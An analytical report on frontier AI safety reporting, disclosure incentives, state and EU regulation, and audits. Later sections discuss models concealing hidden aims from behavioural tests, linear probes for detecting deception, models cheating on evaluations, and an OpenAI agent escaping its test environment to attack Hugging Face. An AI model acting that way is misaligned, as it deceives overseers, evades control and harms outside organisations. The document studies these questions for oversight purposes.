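Dates are the easiest to standardise and would help readers measure timeliness. The state laws require developers to publish the release date, but not the date their staff began using the model. With both dates, anyone could calculate how long a company had used a model before the public received a report on it.

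Incident counts are hard to interpret without the number of test runs. California's attorney general attributes more than 80 losses of control to OpenAI. Eighty would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 test runs but only 0.0008% in ten million. A competitor that reported only five might have run fewer tests, used a narrower definition or missed some incidents. If regulators published raw counts, they could punish the developer that monitored its models most carefully. Plants in the toxics inventory have a similar incentive not to look too hard for pollution, but the EPA's air monitors can sometimes detect what they missed.

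The states also plan to publish anonymised totals of incidents, while the EPA's inventory shows chemical releases "chemical by chemical and factory by factory", according to Brookings. The states' totals could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developers had them, so developers couldn't compare themselves with competitors and investors couldn't tell whose shares to sell.

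Test scores under fixed conditions are the nearest equivalent to pounds of a chemical, because an outsider with the same model and setup can repeat the test, much as a monitor can check a factory's air. But developers can also improve the score without reducing the danger. Cohen gives the example of a company that emits a tiny amount of a known carcinogen and a very large amount of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. If the company has to disclose only the carcinogen, it may spend its money on reducing that and postpone a more useful project. An AI developer might similarly work on the four risks that appear in every report and neglect one that nobody measures.

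Exact figures can also reveal secrets. Cohen describes a company official who tried to reconstruct his own firm's production process from public data on emissions and permits, and came within a few percentage points. Competitors could learn far less about an AI developer from a date or an incident count.

The rest of a safety report can't be reduced to such figures, because a developer has to explain how an attacker might misuse the model, why it expects the safeguards to hold and what would change its mind. A form that accepted only numbers would leave out this reasoning, which regulators need to judge whether the developer ran the right tests. The developer could still make parts of its reasoning checkable, for example by setting a maximum failure rate for its biology filter, but readers would have no agreed standard for how low that rate should be.

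## What pushes the writers of safety reports toward formulaic text?

A developer that publishes a maximum failure rate for its biology filter gives critics a figure to use against it. Whether it publishes one depends on what it expects to gain and lose by being precise. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s. Their early, optimistic result was that, under certain conditions, companies will reveal what they know even if no law requires it.

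### Why silence can look like bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose ten developers have models with safety ratings from 1 to 10, and customers can check any rating a developer publishes. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model has the average rating, 5.5. That is too low for the models rated 6 to 10, so their developers publish. Customers now know that the unpublished ratings are 5 or less, with an average of 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 publish as well. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then the one with a 2. Only the lowest rating remains unpublished, and customers can infer that it is a 1.

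Readers could treat vague text in the same way. If a developer calls a risk "acceptable" and gives no figure, readers would assume the figure is embarrassing.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how the argument fails when disclosure hurts whoever discloses, for example by helping competitors. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing two rating points would. Developers with ratings of 6 or more still publish, but then the process stops. A developer with a 5 would end up with the equivalent of a 3, which is what customers already assume about the five models whose developers stay silent. Half the developers therefore publish nothing, and customers can't tell a dangerous model from a decent one whose developer has a secret to protect.

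The argument also assumes that readers know what the developer knows. If they don't know that the developer ran a sixth biology test, they can't conclude anything when the report omits it.

### An illustrative model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer chooses how specific to make a report, from $s=0$ (generic statements only) to $s=1$ (every relevant particular), so as to maximise

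$$(b+v-l)\,s-\frac{c\,s^2}{2}$$

Here $b$ is the benefit from readers who reward detail, $v$ is the penalty for vagueness, which a more specific report avoids, $l$ is the expected legal cost of making claims someone could dispute, and $c$ is the harm from revealing secrets. Squaring $s$ makes each further detail more harmful than the last. For example, the date of a test reveals almost nothing, but its full method might reveal a secret.

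The developer adds detail until the gain from a little more equals the cost, which happens when $b+v-l=cs$. The best choice is therefore

$$s^*=\frac{b+v-l}{c}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Situation | $b$ | $v$ | $l$ | $c$ | $s^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| A mandate that only raises liability | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| A mandate that also penalises vagueness | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.625 |
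| Confidential filing, regulator tolerates vagueness | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Confidential filing, regulator penalises vagueness | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |

In the second row, a reporting duty halves the detail, because the developer now risks more by being precise and still risks nothing by being vague. The last two rows roughly resemble the Model Reports that go to the AI Office. Secrets are safer there, so $c$ is lower, but customers never see the detail, so they can't reward it. The level of detail then depends almost entirely on whether the AI Office sends vague reports back.

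The state laws probably set $v$ close to zero. They require "summaries" from large developers without defining the word, and the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called the bill "very light-touch". Whether the second row describes California therefore depends on how much the law raised $l$.

### How much does a precise sentence cost?

The statutory penalties are too small to explain much caution. None of the three state laws lets private parties, such as customers and shareholders, sue over its reporting rules, according to a Mondaq guide to the Illinois act. If a company's lawyer thinks a detailed sentence has a 5% chance of drawing a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $50,000, or 0.01% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large".

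Other laws could cost a developer more than SB 53. Even if nobody ever sues under SB 53, a precise claim in a system card could become evidence in a case under older laws, like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November.

Lawyers' advice seems to push writers both toward and away from formulaic text. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's briefing for developers, warns that misleading statements may now bring civil liability and that legal teams will have to decide which test results they can safely withhold. But it cautions against excessive redaction and expects some companies to make existing model cards more specific. A ban on false statements also gives readers more reason to believe honest figures, a benefit the model leaves out.

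Evidence from US annual reports suggests that fear of lawsuits can improve warnings. Nelson and Pritchard found that, while risk disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued wrote longer and more readable warnings than other companies and revised them more from year to year. But those companies could earn legal protection with a meaningful warning, and the state AI laws offer developers nothing similar. A developer that fears a lawsuit might therefore just add paragraphs about the limits of testing and keep its claims about the model general.

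A developer's own promises can cost it more than any fine. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards, or a pause, when a model crossed a danger threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Any developer whose rules require costly action after a clear finding has the same incentive. Writing "we see no significant concern" instead of "we can't rule it out" may spare the company from having to act.

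The incentive to write formulaic text is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, which is increasingly common. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that showing the model had not crossed one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In this case, though, the company wrote more, publishing a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

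Other developers have weakened their promises by rewording them. In one framework that Zhu examined, the developer first wrote that it "will" update its safety case through adversarial testing, and later that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. In another example, the phrase "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils. Google DeepMind used to list what its post-release monitoring would draw on, but now refers only to "post-market monitoring".

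The new laws can't be the only cause of formulaic wording, because safety frameworks were vague while they were still voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

### Secrets worth keeping

Some details are dangerous to publish. An account of how testers got past a biology filter, for example, would help an attacker do the same. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds such a flaw warn the companies that can fix it before telling the public. But they reject secrecy as a general defence, since experience in computer security suggests that coordinated disclosure of flaws makes systems safer.

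A developer could publish how often the filter failed, how many hours the testers spent and when it fixed the problem, without describing the method. Security therefore can't fully explain why a developer would write only that "robust safeguards are in place".

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains that it can't fully study whether a model would help build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant information is classified. The resulting text is short and has no test results, but the company gives a reason that readers can assess. A competitor would probably have to write much the same.

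Companies can more easily use commercial secrets as an excuse for withholding details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model. But OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results and safeguards "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". A summary is harder to challenge than a redaction because it doesn't show readers where something was left out.

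Training methods can be worth a lot of money to a competitor, but the number of attempts an AI model had at each question is worth very little. In the model's terms, $c$ should be high for some parts of a safety report and close to zero for others. A developer that is vague about both kinds of information probably has a motive besides protecting secrets, such as fear of looking worse than its rivals.

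### Borrowed text

Companies that face a new duty often start from somebody else's document. According to Williams and Freund, 11 companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and many modelled theirs on its policy. Anthropic claims its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within a few months. Lawyers now also encourage reuse across states. The guide on Mondaq advises developers to build one compliance programme, including the transparency reports, for California, New York and Illinois.

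A developer could also start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, mainly to fit the EU code, and added requirements from SB 53 in November 2025. A key shows which passages come from the code, which come from SB 53 and which METR added. Anyone can copy the text because METR has given up its copyright. But METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art or believe that the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

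Regulators can supply much of the wording of a definition. OpenAI's governance framework defines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in 45 words, and 41 of them appear in the same order in METR's example. Both definitions follow the one in the EU code, so the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI used METR's example. Shared wording is harmless in a definition and even helpful, because readers can compare two reports only if both mean the same thing by a risk.

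The two documents also take the same exceptions to the six-monthly update of a Model Report from the code, but with a small difference that matters. METR's imaginary developer can skip the update only if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools and settings available to it are all unchanged. OpenAI can skip it if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". A model that gained access to more tools might therefore need an update under METR's wording but not under this part of OpenAI's, though OpenAI does promise an update if new uses or integrations undermine the case for accepting the risk. Software that looked for shared phrases would probably treat the two passages as nearly the same.

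In other places, OpenAI's text would be more specific if it had copied METR's. METR's August 2025 version defines a dangerous hacking ability as a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers "measurable thresholds", but none contains a number. The middle tier, for example, covers a model that gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing bottlenecks.

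METR's template leaves blanks where a company has to supply its own reasoning. In one, the company has to explain why it tests its model at particular points during training. In another, it has to define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has no such tier either. It writes that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may address many of the risks better than testing beforehand.

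### Do AI systems write the reports?

Developers may well use their own AI products to draft safety reports, because those products can write a 200-page document in minutes. There is little public evidence of how much they do this, and none that it has made the reports more formulaic.

Using an AI model to draft reports would make long reports easier to write, but companies would still lose as much by revealing a secret or a bad result. The likely effect is more text with the same number of facts. A model that drafts from the previous report might also repeat it more closely than a human author would. But it could also copy every result from the test records into a table, which a busy engineer might not do.

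AI systems also make the reports faster to read. Zhu used Claude models for much of the sorting in his study of frameworks, a task that would have taken one researcher a very long time by hand. Developers gain less from hiding a change in a long document if critics can find it in an afternoon.

### One document for the law, another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate framework for legal requirements. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said this framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to cover specific legal obligations, and said its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation"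 for how it manages the most serious risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal document | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Stated purpose | SB 53 and other regulatory requirements | "Baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws |
| Voluntary document | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |
| Stated purpose | Best practice, even where it differs from the law | OpenAI's own approach, including practices beyond the law |

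A company has good reasons to keep its legally required framework separate from its voluntary documents. SB 53 makes a large developer follow the framework it publishes under the act, so an ambitious promise in it is a legal risk. In a voluntary document, the company can set a difficult goal, miss it and admit that it did.

Anthropic has used some of this freedom. In February 2026 it added Risk Reports to its voluntary policy. It promises one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Williams and Freund consider them more informative than system cards, because Anthropic has to assess the overall risk and explain why it decided to proceed. They also point out that Anthropic could use a Risk Report to declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and continue anyway. That would be awkward in a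 Model Report, where the company has to justify accepting the risk.

But California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers voluntary documents, so a false test result is equally illegal in either kind of document. Moving text out of the legal document does free the company from the duty to keep its promises, so one would expect promises, rather than results, to disappear from that document.

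OpenAI's documents fit that expectation. The Midas Project's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a promise in the Preparedness Framework to use extra safeguards for certain models with High cyber risk. In May, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that SB 53 requires. That document contains no equivalent promise, and OpenAI writes there that it tailors safeguards to a model's capabilities "as appropriate". If OpenAI broke the older promise today, it could argue that it hadn't broken SB 53's duty to follow its framework. A court might disagree, because OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

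The section on outside experts is even less demanding, and any developer could agree to it. OpenAI "may" ask these experts for input, they "may" include independent evaluators, and OpenAI "may" also rely on published research.

A commitment can also lose detail when a company moves it from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to describe planned security audits that would check a sample of controls and use well-known expert attackers. Zhu found that Anthropic removed this commitment from the policy in February and kept it only in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. But he counted only eight such moves among the 306 changes he traced to existing commitments.

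A legal minimum can also lead companies to do less than they did voluntarily. Microsoft halved how often it discusses improvements to its framework, explaining that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code's minimum is one review a year.

The legal documents also cover subjects that the voluntary ones leave out. In February, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy and stopped mentioning cyber operations. Its compliance framework covers all of these, and in March the company added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation to that framework. Without the law, the company might have written nothing about some of these subjects.

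Anthropic's legal compliance framework seems to follow its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026 and updated the compliance framework to match on 24 July. For 16 days, anyone who read only the compliance framework would have seen the old threshold. This order suggests that the people who decide what counts as dangerous still work on the voluntary policy, and that others then update the text for regulators.

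That division of labour can produce formulaic text without anyone intending it. OpenAI's legal department decides which changes to the governance framework are necessary and oversees them. Lawyers know what the statute requires, but they may not know that a test was badly designed or that a safeguard barely held. Zhu cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who attributed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger partly to specialisation, which kept each group from seeing the whole problem. He finds that this explains why companies leave out changes, but not why they are vaguer about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. To explain that difference, he cites John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described organisations that maintain a formal structure for outsiders and keep it separate from their actual work.

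How well OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangement works will depend on where they put the results for their next models. OpenAI writes that it documents its risk assessments in a Model Report, which it treats as the equivalent of California's transparency report, and that it also publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. A dull compliance framework does little harm if the system cards remain detailed, but readers will lose information they had before the law if OpenAI starts to shorten the cards because it has already met its legal duty elsewhere.

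### Why safety reports may escape the pattern

Most of the evidence on formulaic disclosure comes from thousands of companies whose business changes slowly. Frontier AI developers have more reason to give detail. Only a handful of models currently exceed the threshold in the state laws, so an expert can read every report, compare it with the last one and notice what is missing. Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies best to readers like these, who treat a missing result as a warning and publish their suspicions the same day.

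Models also change too quickly for old results to last. A manufacturer can repeat the same warning about losing key staff for ten years, but a February score on a hacking test is weak evidence about a model released in September. Developers can reuse the explanation of a test, as OpenAI did with its passage on internet access, but they have to run the test again and either report the new number or visibly omit it.

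Imitation can also spread good practices. Williams and Freund hope other companies will publish Risk Reports like Anthropic's, but they worry that competitors will take the easier route of copying Anthropic's weaker promises without the reports.

The laws probably matter most for developers that would otherwise publish very little. Suppose such a developer gains almost nothing from detail, with $b=2$ in the illustrative model and the other values as in the first row. Without a mandate, it writes nothing specific. Under a mandate that raises liability to 4 and sets the penalty for vagueness at 3, its best level of detail rises to $(2+3-4)/8$, or 0.125, which is still a poor report but better than none.

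Anthropic made a similar case for SB 53 when it published its compliance framework, arguing that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. Two months later, it openly dropped its own promise to pause, which was part of its voluntary policy. The law worked as described but didn't preserve the most demanding commitment.

xAI is the nearest thing to a real test of whether the law lifts the weakest reporters. It issued a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. Zhu's data include nine material changes in that revision, of which five were new commitments, three made existing ones stronger and only one made one weaker. The timing suggests that the law had something to do with it. In the next revision, in June 2026, 24 of the 44 material changes weakened a commitment, including the one that removed the numerical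 limit on lying. The law may have persuaded xAI to write more down, but it didn't stop the company from making the text vaguer six months later.

The advantage of having so few reports may not last either. Analysts cited in the guide on Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed the states' threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Nobody is likely to read 200 system cards closely, so a developer with an unremarkable model will have much less to fear from leaving out a result.

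## Can auditors and regulators keep the reports specific and true?

A regulator can ask a company for results it left out of a report. An auditor can inspect the test records, and a state attorney general can sue if the company lied. None of them has much experience doing this with frontier models. The AI Office could not enforce the EU's rules until 2 August 2026, Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and California's attorney general appears to have brought no case under SB 53.

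### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a company complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also request corrective measures under Article 93. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

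Suppose a Model Report gives a 1% failure rate for a biology filter. With the test records, the AI Office could count the attempts, check the arithmetic and see whether the company had left out a bad run. It couldn't learn how well the filter blocks attacks that nobody at the company tried. The AI Office would have to test the model to find that out, and would need testers about as skilled as the company's own.

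### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many had to explain why they hadn't published summaries of their training data, but those summaries have little to do with safety reports.

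Developers of some of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the subjects: how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A company could write "we work closely with outside experts" in a report and still have no good answer when asked what it does with their recommendations.

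It is unclear whether companies had to reply. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the AI Act's rules for AI systems let a company ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. General-purpose models have their own rules. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told a member of the European Parliament that answering would become mandatory in August.

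On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was then still analysing the answers to its August questions, and it has not announced any finding that a company broke the rules.

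### Do questions to one company improve other companies' reports?

The best evidence on the effect of regulators' questions comes from the SEC, which reviews annual reports and sends companies comment letters like the one Eagle Materials received about its pension fund. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) studied companies that had not received a letter. These companies revised their risk factors more the following year if the SEC had criticised those of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the same industry. Their text also became more specific to the company. Presumably their lawyers read the letters to competitors and fixed the same weaknesses before the SEC could write to them.

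This can happen because the SEC publishes its letters once a review is over. The AI Office hasn't published its requests, so a developer that didn't receive one has to rely on press reports and lawyers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, has already written up lessons for other companies from the first requests. The AI Office could spread these lessons better by publishing its questions without the companies' names. A question such as "How many attempts did your testers make at each question?" reveals nothing about the company that received it, and a dozen compliance teams would probably answer it in their next reports.

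More specific reports aren't necessarily more accurate. A company that reads a competitor's letter may add the number of attempts to its own report and still include a score from a badly designed test.

### Forty people for safety

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before enforcement began. Over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. If the unit had to supervise 15 companies, the upper end of what the code's chairs expected, it would have fewer than three people for each, and some of those would be busy writing guidance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure probably covers copyright and other duties as well as safety, so it can't be compared directly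 with the safety unit's current staffing.

The AI Office can also call on a panel of independent scientists, and it has set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. Tips could make a small staff much more effective. Under the code, the AI Office receives only five random samples from each evaluation unless it asks for more, and an employee who has seen a model misbehave can tell the office what to request.

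### Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to a summary of the act in the National Law Review, the auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure that employees follow the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

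An auditor could catch a developer that reported a test it never ran, or one that released a model without the approval its framework requires. But a developer may release several models between audits, so customers could rely on a false transparency report for most of a year before anyone outside the company checked it against the records. The audit would still discourage lying, since the developer would know the check was coming.

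In September 2026, California signed two laws that control who may audit AI companies. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Under Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. An audit report must describe the results, the audit's limitations, any remedies for the problems it found, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

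Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. It also gives developers a modest reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is closer than anything in SB 53 to the protection that US companies earned with meaningful cautionary statements. It could have the same weakness, because developers would benefit from having an audit and might look for the least demanding one.

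### Following the rules and being right

An audit can confirm that a developer complied with its own framework without establishing how risky its models are. A compliance auditor would have no grounds to object if a developer promised in its framework to test every model for biological risk, used a test that was far too easy, and reported the result accurately.

The statements in this table are invented.

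| Statement in a safety report | What the auditor can check from the records | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We ran six biology tests before release | Whether all six took place, and when | The tests may leave out the hardest step in making a weapon |
| The model scored 61% on the hardest test | Whether the logs give 61%, and whether other runs scored higher | The testers may not have elicited everything the model can do |
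| The model did not reach our threshold | Whether 61% is below the threshold in the framework | The threshold may be too high |
| The model has no hidden aims | Whether the company followed its own procedure for looking | The model may have concealed them |

Illinois asks auditors to judge compliance and controls, so they may never have to consider the last column. Their work would still make reports more reliable. Most of the checks in the middle column are routine, but today outsiders need the developer's consent to do them unless they have legal powers to demand the records. But auditors can't easily fault a developer for breaching a vague framework, such as one that promises to use safeguards "as appropriate".

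### Can any test show that a model has no hidden aims?

Seth and Sankarapu address the last row of the table in a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to escape control. Almost all the available evidence comes from watching what models do in tests. A model that hides its objective during the tests produces the same record as a model that never had one, so an auditor can't use the record to tell them apart.

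Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the type of evidence used can't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They don't object to ordinary tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. A model can evidently hack, for example, if it solves a hacking problem.

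They also compare the access each law seems to depend on with the access independent evaluators usually get. They rate SB 53 worst of the seven laws and policies they examine closely, because its claims about catastrophic risk would require evidence from inside the model that outsiders can't obtain. They think better access could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence about a model's internal workings. One technique is the linear probe, a simple program that uses the numbers inside a model as it runs to predict, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a trial in which an outside verifier would repeat three kinds of internal test in a secure computing environment, so the developer would not have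 to hand over the model. An independent body would set the minimum standards in advance, and the verifier would publish the result even if the tests failed.

### How strong is the argument?

The central point is correct if a model hides its aims perfectly. It is weaker if the model sometimes slips. Let $h$ be the chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden aim, and let $q$ be the chance that such a model gets through one test without revealing it. If a model without a hidden aim always passes, and the tests are independent, the chance that a model which has passed $n$ tests has a hidden aim is

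$$P=\frac{h\,q^n}{h\,q^n+(1-h)}$$

Suppose $h$ is 10%. If a model never slips ($q=1$), the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. If $q=0.9$, passing 20 tests lowers the chance to about 1.3%. But if the model passes all 20 because it recognises each as a test in the same way, they amount to a single test, and the chance falls only to about 9%. More tests therefore help only if they differ enough that a model can't spot them all.

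Ordinary testing still finds serious problems in current models. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. But these cases can't show how many problems testing misses.

When deception is rare, most of the answers that a linear probe flags may be honest. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and an auditor runs a probe on 100,000 answers. It would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flag about 1% of the honest ones, or 999. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged answers would be deceptive. The auditor would have far fewer answers to read, but would still need to check which ones were deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge a related danger, that developers could replace weak evidence from behaviour with equally weak evidence from probes, so they want three kinds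 of internal evidence that agree with one another.

The paper's reading of SB 53 is its least convincing part. California requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made, which it can do without claiming that its model has no hidden aims. The paper also says that California's legislature dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, but SB 53 does have penalties. The paper's argument applies better to the EU code, which requires a company to justify accepting the risk of losing control of its model.

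An auditor can verify a statement such as "We ran 20 tests for hidden aims and found none." A regulator that required developers to state that a model has no hidden aims would be asking for a claim nobody can support. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that if the internal evidence also turns out to be unreliable, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of reporting

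The July attack on Hugging Face tested whether regulators would learn of a serious failure. It began during an evaluation of hacking skills, when an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to its test environment. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

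The EU's reporting duty partly worked, but even a strict deadline can't make companies report incidents they haven't noticed. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and had found that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

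In response, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. That is about one run in 47,000, so an official who read a few runs at random would almost certainly have missed them. Auditors could require companies to search their complete logs, or search the logs themselves.

The companies may also dispute whether the AI Act applied. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts this exemption but argues that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as the first test of the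 question. One of OpenAI's two models was already on sale or about to be, so the Commission's case may be stronger for that model than for the unreleased one.

In California, the breach probably didn't count as a "critical safety incident". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control has to result in death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but there is no sign of the required $1 billion in damage. The remaining criterion covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. OpenAI could answer that its agents broke into another company's systems and that this didn't materially raise catastrophic risk.

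Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September supports this reading. In it, he asked experts to consider extending incident reports to loss-of-control events, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered an event like this one. A developer might therefore not have to tell its home state if its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

### Who enforces SB 53?

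ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The prediction has largely been correct. A watchdog based its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's documents, and the attorney general began his investigation after an attack that was already in the news.

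Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rates the act "vague" on accountability, mainly because the act doesn't require independent audits. The criticism fits the safety frameworks, in which developers describe what they plan to do, but not the transparency reports, which must summarise assessments that have already taken place. A developer that lies about the results breaks the law, but no official routinely looks at the records that would expose the lie.

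### Proposals for stronger checks, and what they would cost

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main recommendations that Newsom's experts made in their November report. They said the state should set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. With common standards, an auditor could fault a company for setting a weak threshold as well as for breaking its own commitments.

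In *Trust but Verify*, published eight days earlier, Singer, Bateman and colleagues leave more to the companies. They want developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. They warn that acting too early may lock governments into rules that don't work. They do agree that California needs more capable evaluators and better information about serious incidents. Newsom's approach would make reports more comparable, but officials would have to update the standards every few months to keep up with the models.

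Large developers should be able to afford audits. A hypothetical $2 million audit would equal 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to commission one in Illinois. Duplicate audits could raise the cost, though SB 813 requires the state to accept earlier audits that met similar requirements. Delay is probably a more serious objection than cost, because a developer that waits a month for an outside tester may lose customers to one that doesn't. Seth and Sankarapu would limit the burden by fixing the computing budget for each check in advance, and they imagine an audit that takes 72 hours.

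Independence is harder to secure. Under the Illinois act the developer hires the auditor, who may not want to lose the client. California will make independent verification organisations disclose funding that could affect their independence, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. Few people have the necessary expertise, and they change employers. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, but AB 1405's 12-month rule, as Mondaq describes it, covers people who come from the developer and not auditors who hope to work there next.

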